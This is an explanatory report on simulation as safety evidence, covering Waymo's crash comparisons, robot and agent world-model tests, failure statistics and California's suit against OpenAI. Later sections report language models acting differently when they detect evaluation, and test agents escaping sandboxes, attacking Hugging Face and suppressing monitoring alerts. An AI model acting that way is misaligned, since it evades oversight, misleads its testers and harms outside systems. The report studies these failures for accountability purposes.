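*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared NIEON with Waymo's software in 16 simulated conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes. The software reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93 percent and NIEON by 84 percent. According to Waymo's 2022 post, the software avoided 75 percent of the collisions and NIEON avoided 62.5 percent. With 16 conflicts, that is 12 against 10, a difference of two crashes. The injury result is somewhat stronger, because the software did better than NIEON in every simulated event.

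### Three-tenths of a second

Waymo's statement about Santa Monica did not give the human's reaction time or braking force. A rough version of the calculation is still possible. For a car that brakes steadily,

v² = v₀² − 2ad

where v₀ is the speed at which it starts braking, a is the deceleration, d is the distance it covers while braking, and v is its speed at the end of that distance. Assume hard braking, at 7 meters per second squared. From 17 mph (7.6 meters per second), the car needs 3.6 meters to slow to 6 mph but only 1.3 meters to slow to 14. The simulated human must therefore have started braking 2.3 meters later. At 7.6 meters per second, that takes 0.3 seconds.

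Small changes in this delay have a large effect on the impact speed. A human 0.2 seconds slower than the software would have hit the girl at 12 mph, and one 0.4 seconds slower at 16 mph. A human 0.5 seconds slower would not have braked before the impact. Attentive drivers presumably differ by at least a tenth of a second, so the model should output a range of speeds.

The exact braking force matters less, as long as both drivers brake equally hard. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of AI driving models, allows emergency braking of up to 8 meters per second squared, which would shorten the delay to 0.26 seconds. But a human driver who reacted as fast as the software and braked a little over a third as hard would also have hit the girl at 14 mph. Without the simulation's inputs, nobody can tell which of these drivers Waymo simulated.

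Peer review doesn't settle this, because the reviewers assessed the general method, not its use on this crash. The court in *Bullock* drew the same distinction when it refused to accept a program's reputation as proof that a particular analysis was reliable.

### Would a careful driver have been going slower?

Both drivers in Waymo's comparison approach at 17 mph, and the result depends heavily on that speed. If the Waymo had been going just over 1 mph slower, it would probably have stopped before it reached her. With any steady braking force, the distance in which the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 would have been enough to stop it from √(17² − 6²), or 15.9 mph. A slower car also travels less far before it starts to brake, so a longer reaction time would not change the conclusion.

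The table shows what happens at lower speeds if the software starts braking after 0.7 seconds and the human after 1 second. Those times are illustrative, but the 0.3-second gap comes from Waymo's figures.

| Speed when the child appears | Software (0.7 seconds) | Attentive human (1 second) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops 1 meter short | Hits her at 8 mph |
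| 13 mph | Stops 2.4 meters short | Stops 0.7 meters short |

A human driving at 13 mph does better than the software at 17 mph, despite reacting more slowly. The girl had also nearly made it past the car, which hit her with the corner farther from where she came out. A car that arrived a moment later might have missed her even without stopping.

The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, so the Waymo was traveling well below it. But a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, which a car at 17 mph covers in 1.6 seconds.

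Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argued in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the right comparison is a careful and competent driver who slows down when a situation looks risky. He wrote that NIEON measures the reaction to a child who has already appeared, not whether the car should have been more cautious beforehand. He considered a child emerging from between cars at drop-off time an ordinary event: "it's called a Friday at school dropoff." Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, said in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that Waymo should release its video so that people could see what the child was doing before she emerged.

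Waymo's research contains a partial reply. Scanlon and colleagues distinguish between staying out of a conflict and avoiding a collision once one has begun, and they used NIEON to study only the second. Waymo had examined the first in an earlier study, in which its simulated software prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal collisions without any urgent maneuver, for example by slowing early to let another car turn. Dividing the research this way is sensible, but the 14 mph figure cannot establish an overall safety benefit in Santa Monica, because the calculation assumes that the conflict has already begun.

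Koopman has the better argument about what the model leaves out. But he has not shown that careful drivers would have passed the school at less than 16 mph, and many human drivers may go faster than 17 mph. Someone could check this fairly easily by measuring the speeds of cars on that block on school mornings.

### The federal investigations

NHTSA opened an investigation on January 28, the day Waymo published its claim. According to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, which is essentially Koopman's question. The investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles and will also examine whether they obey posted speed limits.

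NHTSA asked Waymo for copies of every simulation and analysis related to the crash, and for video of the 30 seconds before contact. The published text of Waymo's reply contains these requests but no answers. The agency may therefore be able to check the 14 mph figure, but the public cannot.

The NTSB is investigating separately and intends to issue safety recommendations. CarPro's *NHTSA to Driverless Cars*, citing Reuters, reported in mid-2026 that both investigations were still open. Neither agency appears to have published a finding since.

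### Thirteen thousand staged surprises

Waymo uses NIEON mainly to set the passing grade for tests it runs before its cars operate in a new area with nobody at the wheel. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo employees Kusano, Beatty and colleagues describe how the company prepared for San Francisco and central Phoenix. It simulated more than 13,000 scenarios in which another road user does something surprising, such as jumping from the back of a parked truck. In each of 35 groups of scenarios, the software had to do at least as well as NIEON on both collisions and likely serious injuries. Kusano and colleagues report that the software passed, but not by how much.

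Waymo built most of the scenarios from sensor recordings made on a test track, sometimes changing the speed or position of the other road users. To validate the simulator, it ran the same software in about 70 scenarios staged on the track with soft mannequins. The simulation had to produce at least as many collisions as the track did, and in most runs the simulated car had to be level with the real one or ahead of it. This is a good check because it guards against a simulator that makes the software look safer than it is. But it works only with targets a car can safely hit, so it did not cover crashes with other vehicles, which made up 52 percent of the scenarios.

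Waymo also checked its library of scenarios for gaps. It reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on occasions when a test driver had taken over from the software on a real road. A quarter of them matched no scenario in the library, so Waymo added new ones to cover them. The EU's vehicle-approval rules call for manufacturers to justify their choice of scenarios, and a count like this is useful evidence, even though it showed that the library was incomplete.

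The tests have the same limitation as the Santa Monica claim. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new version of the software braked earlier and harder than the old one, which had passed close by the pedestrian. The new version also changed the time at which NIEON began to respond, which suggests that the simulated human takes its approach to each scene from the software. If the software approaches too fast, so does the simulated human it is compared with. The Santa Monica crash would have counted as a tie on collisions, because the software and the simulated human both hit the child.

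### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026 Waymo announced a simulator called the Waymo World Model. It adapts Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes, to produce the camera images and laser distance readings a Waymo car would receive. Engineers can type a request for snow or nightfall, or replay a recorded drive along a different route. The company's examples include a tornado, a flooded street and an encounter with an elephant.

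Waymo said that simulating such events "creates a more rigorous safety benchmark." The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations. The announcement therefore shows that the model can generate convincing scenes, but not that a car's behavior in those scenes predicts its behavior on a road. About three years earlier, Kusano and colleagues had written that anyone relying heavily on synthetic scenarios should also validate the sensor simulation. Waymo could run the same scenes on a track and in the World Model, as it did with its 70 scenarios and as robotics researchers do with their own world models.

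The World Model needs less validation when Waymo uses it to train its software than when Waymo uses it as evidence of safety. A generated elephant that moves unrealistically may still train the software to brake for large animals, and later tests can catch any errors this introduces. But if Waymo cites the same scene as evidence that its cars are safe around elephants, the unrealistic movement could make that conclusion wrong.

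Training and testing software in the same simulator creates a further problem, because the software can learn to score well by exploiting the simulator's quirks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* explains that the company both trains and tests its software in simulation. The software, the simulator and the "Critic" that grades the driving all derive from one underlying model. If that model is wrong about how children move, the simulated children may move in the same wrong way that the software predicts, and the Critic may fail to detect the error. Waymo has some protection, since a separate system in the car checks each planned path. The company also writes that "no amount of simulation" can reproduce the range of situations its cars meet when driving themselves.

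Outsiders can inspect only part of this evidence. They can read the papers on NIEON and the crash tests, but the papers do not include the 13,000 scenarios. They can also download the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which records how vehicles and people moved around the company's cars. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) compared it with independently collected data from Phoenix and cautioned against treating it as an unquestioned benchmark for driver behavior. An outsider who used the dataset to build an alternative to NIEON could therefore misjudge how human drivers react.

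### The record on real roads

Waymo's strongest evidence comes from actual driving. The company reports that its cars have driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver, with less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers would have had. It has also claimed a twelvefold reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, a December 2025 news report.

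These figures reflect everything the crash tests leave out, including sensor failures and the speed at which a car approaches a school. They also partly address Koopman's objection, because cars that were habitually careless around pedestrians would probably injure more of them. But Waymo made the comparisons itself, and they depend on finding human drivers who cover similar roads. The cars could also do well on average but poorly in one kind of situation.

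School buses appear to be such a situation. Austin's school district reported that Waymo cars illegally passed a school bus 19 times in the 2025–26 school year, at least five of them after a software update on November 17, 2025, that Waymo said would help. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents the agency counted happened after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

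Waymo reported no collisions in these incidents, so its crash statistics do not include them. The company says it rigorously tests improvements in its simulator before releasing them. If it did so with this one, the tests did not reveal a problem that soon appeared with real buses.

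## World-model tests of robots and software agents: how well they predict behavior

Waymo's announcement of its World Model included no comparison with real driving, but robotics researchers have published such comparisons for their own world models, mostly for robot arms that move objects around a table. The best of these models rank policies almost correctly, but they predict failure rates less reliably, and most safety claims are about failure rates. World models that imitate websites and software tools sometimes get even the ranking wrong.

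### How the test works

To test whether a robot can pack a lunch bag, a developer can start with a real image from the robot's cameras and a written instruction. The policy chooses a short movement, the world model generates the images that the cameras would record during it, and these two steps repeat until the task ends. A person or another AI model then watches the video and scores it.

World-model tests are attractive because testing real robots takes a lot of labor. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project in which 2,500 runs on a real robot took 100 hours of human work.

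Both the world model and the judge can make mistakes. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists physically impossible events, such as objects appearing, vanishing or changing shape, as an unsolved problem. If the lunch bag drifts two inches in the generated video, the policy will reach for the wrong place, and the error will spoil the rest of the run.

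Ma and colleagues found that a world model's value as a test depended mainly on whether its images kept following the robot's commands over a long run, and much less on how realistic they looked. They scored videos out of three, giving two points to an ugly video with the correct outcome and one to a convincing video with the wrong outcome. A jury might well prefer the convincing video despite its wrong outcome.

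### Google DeepMind's test of its own robots

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team adapted the company's Veo video generator to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would see. The team tested eight versions of a Gemini policy on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typing errors or were in another language. Each run lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. Across these and later experiments, the team checked the simulator against more than 1,600 real trials.

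The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, but its success rates were lower than the real ones.

The team also edited the starting images to create unfamiliar scenes, then built the same scenes on a real table. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object to pick up would hurt performance most and stray plush toys would hurt it least. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, where 1 would mean the points fell exactly on a rising straight line. This is modest evidence because it covers only four kinds of change.

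The team tested safety by generating scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous instruction. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand with its gripper. When told to close a laptop, it did so without first removing a pair of scissors. The real robot behaved in the same unsafe way when the team staged these scenes with props.

These two findings are convincing regardless of the simulator's accuracy, because the real robot confirmed them. But the team published examples without a failure rate. It also restaged scenes in which the simulator had already shown a problem, which cannot reveal dangers that the simulator missed. The simulator's low success rates do not provide a safety margin either. If a simulated robot fails to pick up a knife, the simulation cannot show it cutting someone with that knife, so a simulator that underestimates a robot's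 skill may also underestimate the harm it can do.

Eight seconds is also short, and the team described consistent simulations of a minute or more as a goal it had not yet reached. It reported trouble with small objects, including one that appeared from nowhere while the robot was handling something else.

### RoboWorld and the 0.989 correlation

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested longer runs, using eight publicly available policies that already had scores on RoboArena, a benchmark of real robots in many locations. Each run started from the first camera images of a real RoboArena trial and lasted 30 seconds in the world model. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the 4,186 resulting videos from 0 to 5. The policies' scores in the world model had a correlation of 0.989 with their scores on real robots.

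This is a strong result, partly because the policies were not just versions of one model. It also took only about 100 hours of computing on a single high-end chip. But the 0.989 correlation is for a score that gives partial credit. A run can earn 3 points if the world model breaks down just as the robot touches the right object. This sensibly avoids penalizing the policy for the simulator's errors, but it means that an average score of 3 is not a 60 percent success rate. When Jeon and colleagues counted only successes, the correlation was 0.901.

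They also generated scenes in places where few people could test a robot, such as a spacecraft and a nuclear facility. The policies' scores there had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary RoboArena scores, so the simulated ranking stayed much the same when the scenery changed. No robot had worked in a real spacecraft for comparison, so it is unknown whether real robots would keep that ranking there.

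### A correct ranking with the wrong failure rate

Suppose three policies fail in 2, 10 and 20 percent of real attempts, and a simulator predicts failure rates of 1, 5 and 10 percent. The simulator ranks the policies correctly, and its predictions correlate perfectly with the real rates, but it predicts only half of the failures. A developer could rely on it to choose which policy to release, but would be wrong by a factor of two in telling customers that the best policy fails once in a hundred attempts.

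Errors of this size do occur. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares two world models' predictions for eight policies with results from a conventional simulator. One of them, a publicly available video model adapted to the task, achieved a correlation of 0.91. But it put the best policy's success rate at about 67 percent instead of 85, an error of 18.3 points that more than doubled the predicted failure rate. The new PrimeSim model ranked all eight policies correctly and was off by 2.8 points on average and 7 at most. Because the reference was a simulator, neither result shows how well the models predict real robots.

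World models can also make robots look too good. In tests reported in *DreamTrue* (2026), existing models invented successful endings for failed grasps. The line that best fitted their results was

simulated success = 0.919 × reference success + 0.087

so a policy that never succeeded would still have scored almost 9 percent. An improved model reduced the average error from 12.9 points to 7.1, and its errors nearly canceled out across all 24 test conditions. That cancellation is little comfort to a customer who uses the robot in only one of those conditions.

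*ProWorld* (2026) gives a plausible reason for the invented successes: the recordings used for training mostly show robots succeeding, so a world model learns little about what happens when an action fails. Adding failed attempts to the training data reduced the problem.

The best match with real robots comes from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026). Over 90 matched sessions, a world model's predicted success rates for six policies were within 2.4 points of the real rates on average, which shows that large errors aren't inevitable. However, the test replayed actions the robots had already taken, so the policies never had to react to the model's mistakes.

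Success rates also mix failures of very different importance. A robot that drops a sponge and one that puts the sponge on a hot stove have both failed to put it in the sink. *WorldFailBench* (2026) covers seven world models and measures how often each type of failure occurs. The models' average errors in estimating planning and execution failures ranged from 16 to 34 points. The model that best matched the policies' overall success rates did worse on both types of failure. So a developer cannot use good agreement on overall success to support a claim about one dangerous kind of mistake.

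Even an average error of 2.4 points is too large for many safety claims. The strongest policy in the PrimeSim comparison failed 15 percent of the time. A claim that a robot injures someone in fewer than one attempt in a thousand is far outside the range these studies have validated.

### Will the agreement hold for a new policy?

A world model can mispredict two policies' scores and still rank the policies correctly if its errors are similar for both. For example, if every simulated object is slightly too slippery, two similar policies will lose about the same number of points. A policy that grips objects differently may lose more or fewer points, so its ranking could be wrong.

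*World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) tests this idea on two simulated bodies, a walker and a running cheetah. For the walker, the world model ranked 4.4 percent of policy pairs in the wrong order when both policies came from the same training run, and 19.1 percent when they came from separate runs that began with different random numbers. The pattern did not hold for the cheetah, so similarity between policies is not a dependable guide either. Starting both policies from the same position hardly helped, because they soon moved into different situations and encountered different errors in the model.

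The eight policies in the Gemini study were all variants of one model, so its ranking result is good evidence about the next variant of that model but weaker evidence about a competitor's robot or a redesigned one. Similarly, PC-Crash's record in simulating cars was weak evidence about how well it simulated their occupants.

### Simulated websites and software tools

For a software agent, the world model is often a language model that simulates a website or program. For example, when the agent types a search, the language model writes the results page.

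In *From Word to World* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues trained two such models on tens of thousands of recorded sessions, then compared seven agents' success in the real text-based environments and in the simulated ones. The table gives results for one of the models.

| Environment | Agent | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | Average of seven agents | 61.5% | 58.2% |
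| Science tasks | GPT-4-turbo | 36.8% | 50.0% |
| Science tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.0% | 45.6% |
| Online shopping | Average of seven agents | 30.2% | 21.8% |
| Online shopping | GPT-5 | 51.0% | 33.0% |

The averages for household chores are close, but the simulator reversed the order of GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the science tasks. The second world model ranked them correctly but showed a gap of 6 points when the real gap was 29.

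The simulators were worst at online shopping, where an agent can search for almost anything. The first model predicted the shop's next page exactly 79 percent of the time. If errors were independent, it would get ten pages in a row right only about 9 percent of the time, though many errors would not affect the outcome. At first, the actions that one agent chose in the simulator worked in the real shop only 56 percent as often as actions it chose in the shop itself. When Li and colleagues started the simulation with real search results, they worked almost as often.

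The simulators were also less consistent for weaker agents, which did things the agent in the training recordings seldom did. This is a problem for safety testing, because the behavior testers most want to catch is likely to be unusual.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading language models on single steps. Each model was given the current state of a simulated system and the code of the tool an agent was using, and had to predict the tool's reply and every resulting change in the system. The models got the resulting state right at least 99 percent of the time when nothing should change, but only 10 to 23 percent of the time when something should. One recurring mistake was leaving out side effects of the main action.

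Suppose an agent cancels a customer's order. The simulator replies "order canceled" but fails to predict that the real system would also cancel the customer's warranty, so the simulated record doesn't show the harm the agent has done. This mismatch was common. For four of the seven models, at least half of the wrong predictions about complicated changes came with a reply that was exactly right.

The benchmark is strict in that one wrong field makes the whole state count as wrong, even though some fields, such as the time recorded by a clock, are impossible to predict. Liu and colleagues also ran the main tests with the models' extended reasoning turned off. Even so, a simulator that tends to omit unwanted side effects is a poor choice for safety tests, which are meant to detect them.

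A language model can also write the simulator as a formal set of rules, which people can read and software can check. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on this task, three times each for nine simple games. Of the 135 results, 134 passed strict mechanical checks, such as whether the probabilities added up to one, but only 28 matched the researchers' own reference version.

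The two counts correspond roughly to verification and validation. The software almost always ran correctly, but it usually described a different game. In a bidding game, Claude Opus 5 added bid amounts that the instructions ruled out, which changed the strategies available to the players. Djaffal and colleagues caution that one situation can have several reasonable models, so some mismatches may be harmless. The result still means that passing automated checks does not establish that a generated simulator is faithful.

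### Correcting the simulator with real trials

A developer can measure a simulator's error and subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this by running some trials twice, once on a real robot and once in a simulation of the same scene. In its simplest form, their estimate is

real success ≈ S + (r − s)

where S is the success rate in a large set of simulated runs, and r and s are the real and simulated success rates in the matched runs.

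Suppose a robot succeeds in 96 percent of 10,000 simulated runs. In 200 matched runs, it succeeds 95 percent of the time in simulation and 88 percent in reality, so the simulator overstates the success rate by 7 points. Subtracting 7 points from the original 96 percent gives a corrected estimate of 89 percent, which raises the estimated failure rate from 4 percent to 11 percent.

The uncertainty depends on how often the matched runs disagree. Say 18 of the 200 pairs do: in 16 the simulated robot succeeds and the real one fails, and in 2 it is the other way around. The standard error of the correction is

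√((0.09 − 0.07²) / 200) = 0.021

where 0.09 is the share of pairs that disagree and 0.07 is the average difference. Doubling this gives a margin of about 4 points, so the real success rate is probably between 85 and 93 percent. The 10,000 simulated runs add almost nothing to the margin.

The 10,000 simulated runs also added surprisingly little precision. The 200 real trials alone would have given an estimate of 88 percent with a margin of 4.5 points. Without a simulator, the developer would have needed about 246 real trials to get the same precision as with one, so the simulated runs added only as much as about 46 more real trials. If 40 pairs had disagreed instead of 18, the margin would have grown to 6 points, and the developer would have done better to ignore the simulator.

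Badithela and colleagues found much the same in practice. Their method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20 to 25 percent when simulated and real results were moderately or strongly correlated, but did not reduce it when they were uncorrelated. They used a conventional physics simulator and suggested checking whether learned world models match reality closely enough to serve the same purpose.

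The correction also assumes that the matched scenes are a random sample of the situations the claim covers. If a developer chooses easy scenes for the real trials, the measured error will be too small. An opposing lawyer should ask who picked the scenes and when.

### What zero failures can prove

A developer may report that a robot never failed. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately

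p = 3/n

After 200 trials without a failure, a developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1.5 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in 100,000 takes 300,000. The trials have to represent the variety of real use, so repeating one scene 3,000 times does not count.

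Running those trials in simulation would save little work, because a developer would still need thousands of real trials to support the one-in-a-thousand claim this way. Suppose the robot succeeds in all 10,000 simulated runs and in all 200 matched runs, both real and simulated. The failure rate inside the simulator is then below 0.03 percent. But the simulated robot could still succeed where the real one fails in as many as 1.5 percent of cases, and more simulated runs will not lower that figure.

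Simulation can still help establish a low failure rate if developers use it to focus real trials on the scenes most likely to go wrong, as in Google DeepMind's safety tests. They then have to account for having chosen unusually hard cases, and the simple 3/n rule no longer applies.

### Getting the same answer twice

An opponent who wants to check a world-model test has to repeat it. Video generators start from random noise, so two runs of the same scene can end differently unless both use the same random seed, the number that determines the noise. A developer who reran a failed test until it passed could also mislead people by truthfully reporting only the success, so developers should record both the seed and the number of attempts.

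Researchers may be unable to repeat a test exactly when another company hosts the model. Djaffal and colleagues sent each request three times, using the setting meant to minimize randomness. All three attempts produced equivalent simulators for only 15 of the 45 combinations of language model and game.

The judge can also change the result. When Jeon and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation with real robots fell from 0.989 to 0.944. The judge's instructions mattered more than the choice of judge. Letting GPT-4o use the robot's wrist camera to decide whether a task had succeeded lowered the rank correlation from 0.970 to 0.862, because that view contained more errors. The order of the policies stayed largely the same under both judges. The judge may no longer be available by the time of a trial, so the videos are worth keeping for people to watch again.

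These details also affect the correction for simulator error. Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed for the real and simulated runs and averaged the simulated results over slightly different starting positions. A developer who updates the world model, the policy or the judge has to measure the simulator's error again.

### Agents that recognize a test

All of these methods assume that an agent behaves the same way in tests and in real use, but language models can often tell the two apart. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time. The human comparison group would do so 92 percent of the time.

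Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognize a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, reported in September 2025 that models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning showed awareness of being tested, and more when the researchers removed that awareness. In its February 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that Apollo had seen the model remark on being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

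None of this work used a learned simulator, and a policy that only moves a robot arm is unlikely to act differently in a test. But a world model could make the problem worse for software agents, because errors such as nonsensical search results in a shop, or an account balance that does not change after a payment, may reveal that the environment is fake. Matched trials might not expose the difference in behavior, because an agent could also recognize a carefully staged real trial as a test.

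Regulators have dealt with machines that perform better during tests than in normal use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, then turned up the pollution controls. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In May 2020, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held the company liable to a buyer because it had deliberately deceived the approval authority. That December, the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that software that improves emission controls during approval tests is an illegal "defeat device," even if the improvement sometimes occurs in normal driving.

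Volkswagen's engineers deliberately designed the software to detect tests, whereas test awareness in language models appears to be an unplanned result of training. A developer that did not know about it has not committed Volkswagen's deception, but one that knows its agent behaves better in tests and cites the results without saying so is much harder to defend. The test is equally misleading about the agent's behavior whether or not anyone intended it. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap in Volkswagen's results by measuring emissions from cars on ordinary roads. The closest equivalent for a software agent is to compare its test results with records of what it does for real users.

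## California v. OpenAI: safety claims about agent testing in court

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over how it tested AI agents and what it told the public about the tests. OpenAI ran the tests in sandboxes, computer environments that are supposed to have no route to the outside world, and the state alleges that the company made them sound safer than they were. No court is known to have ruled on these allegations. The case is not about whether a court should admit a simulation, but a developer that announces "our agent passed 10,000 simulated tests" is also describing its testing to the public, and several laws govern what evidence it needs.

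### What OpenAI said about its tests

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California says about 700 agents attacked over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks to measure their true ability, as KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains. That is a reasonable way to measure a dangerous skill, but it left the sandbox and monitoring as the main protection for outsiders.

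California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave the public misleading assurances that it tested models in secure sandboxes and monitored them robustly. Bonta summarizes these assurances as "strict control" and "constant oversight."

The allegation about monitoring looks stronger than the one about the sandbox. A sandbox can fail even if its designers took reasonable care, so the escape alone doesn't prove that OpenAI had described the sandbox misleadingly. The state would have a better case if OpenAI never checked that the sandbox was isolated. In August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it had "failed to confirm" this. The alleged failure resembles EPA's decision to rely on its pollution model without checking it at the two Ohio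 plants.

The claim of "constant oversight" is harder to reconcile with the state's account. Bonta says that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack, and that it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. Whether the staff ignored the signs or missed them makes little difference to the deception claim, because California requires proof only that a company's statements were likely to deceive the public, not that the company meant to deceive anyone.

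According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI did not carry out the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks. This may be the easiest allegation to test, because a judge can compare a promise of continuous monitoring with the logs, while a promise of "robust" monitoring is more open to dispute.

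### More than 80 losses of control

Bonta says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

The figure of 80 incidents is weak evidence of how often agents escape, because it comes without the number of tests or a definition of losing control. Eighty incidents in a thousand tests would be alarming, but 80 in a hundred million might mean that the company was good at catching small problems. The gap between 80 and 27 is more useful to the state because it suggests that the public had incomplete information, though the two counts may cover different periods or use different definitions.

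The state says it can't resolve such questions because OpenAI has withheld details of the incidents. As Johnson reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026), Bonta accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. *Pickett* involved the same kind of dispute over access, but an attorney general can demand records before suing. The August letter from the other states also told OpenAI to preserve its records on test safety, monitoring and earlier incidents, and warned that a court could penalize it if it didn't.

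### Deception and public nuisance

Bonta claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that it created a public nuisance, which is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the community shares. On the nuisance claim, the state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

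The nuisance and Unfair Competition Law claims need different evidence. Reckless tests could create a nuisance even if the company described them honestly, and a company could violate the Unfair Competition Law by lying about its monitoring even if no agent ever escaped. The nuisance claim may be harder to prove because the state wants an order that covers future tests. The attack on Hugging Face has already happened, so the state will have to show that the danger continues despite any changes OpenAI has made since July.

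The state wants the court to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also seeks restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counts once, the maximum is 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. If the court instead counts each time a Californian received a misleading statement, a million such instances would bring the maximum to $5 billion. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge counted misleading communications individually.

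OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the state appeared to be singling out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The point about other labs may help OpenAI against the nuisance claim, where a judge could ask what a reasonable developer would have done. It does not help much against the deception claim, because OpenAI's assurances could be misleading even if every lab has the same problem.

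OpenAI's reports could help either side. According to Boone, the company reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Publishing this makes the company look more open than the state suggests, but it also supports the state's argument that the monitoring was weak.

The complaint appears to be the latest step in the case. As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a ruling, a hearing or a formal answer from OpenAI.

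### The nonprofits' suit

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in the same San Francisco court. They too rely on the Unfair Competition Law and call the companies' conduct a public nuisance. But they object to the development of advanced AI itself, and ask the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

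California says that OpenAI's reassurances were misleading, whereas the nonprofits say that the companies' warnings are true. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the nonprofits quote executives on the risk of catastrophe and add, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They argue that the developers know of no reliable way to control their systems.

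The nonprofits seek much more than California does, and on a more ambitious legal theory. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs like the nonprofits can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. California's Supreme Court made this requirement easier to meet in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), ruling that an organization may qualify if it had to divert staff time to respond to the practice.

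Test results could matter in this suit as a defense. If a developer cited simulations as proof that it can control its agents, the judge would have to decide whether the simulations were admissible and how much they showed. California's case could depend on what OpenAI said and what its staff did, without any dispute over a simulation.

Other states have made similar demands. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that the request was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had additional safeguards. Headwaters Wire reports that, according to California, the pause lasted from September 25 to October 1. OpenAI's promise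 was specific enough that a court could ask which safeguards it added in those six days.

### The FTC: evidence before the claim

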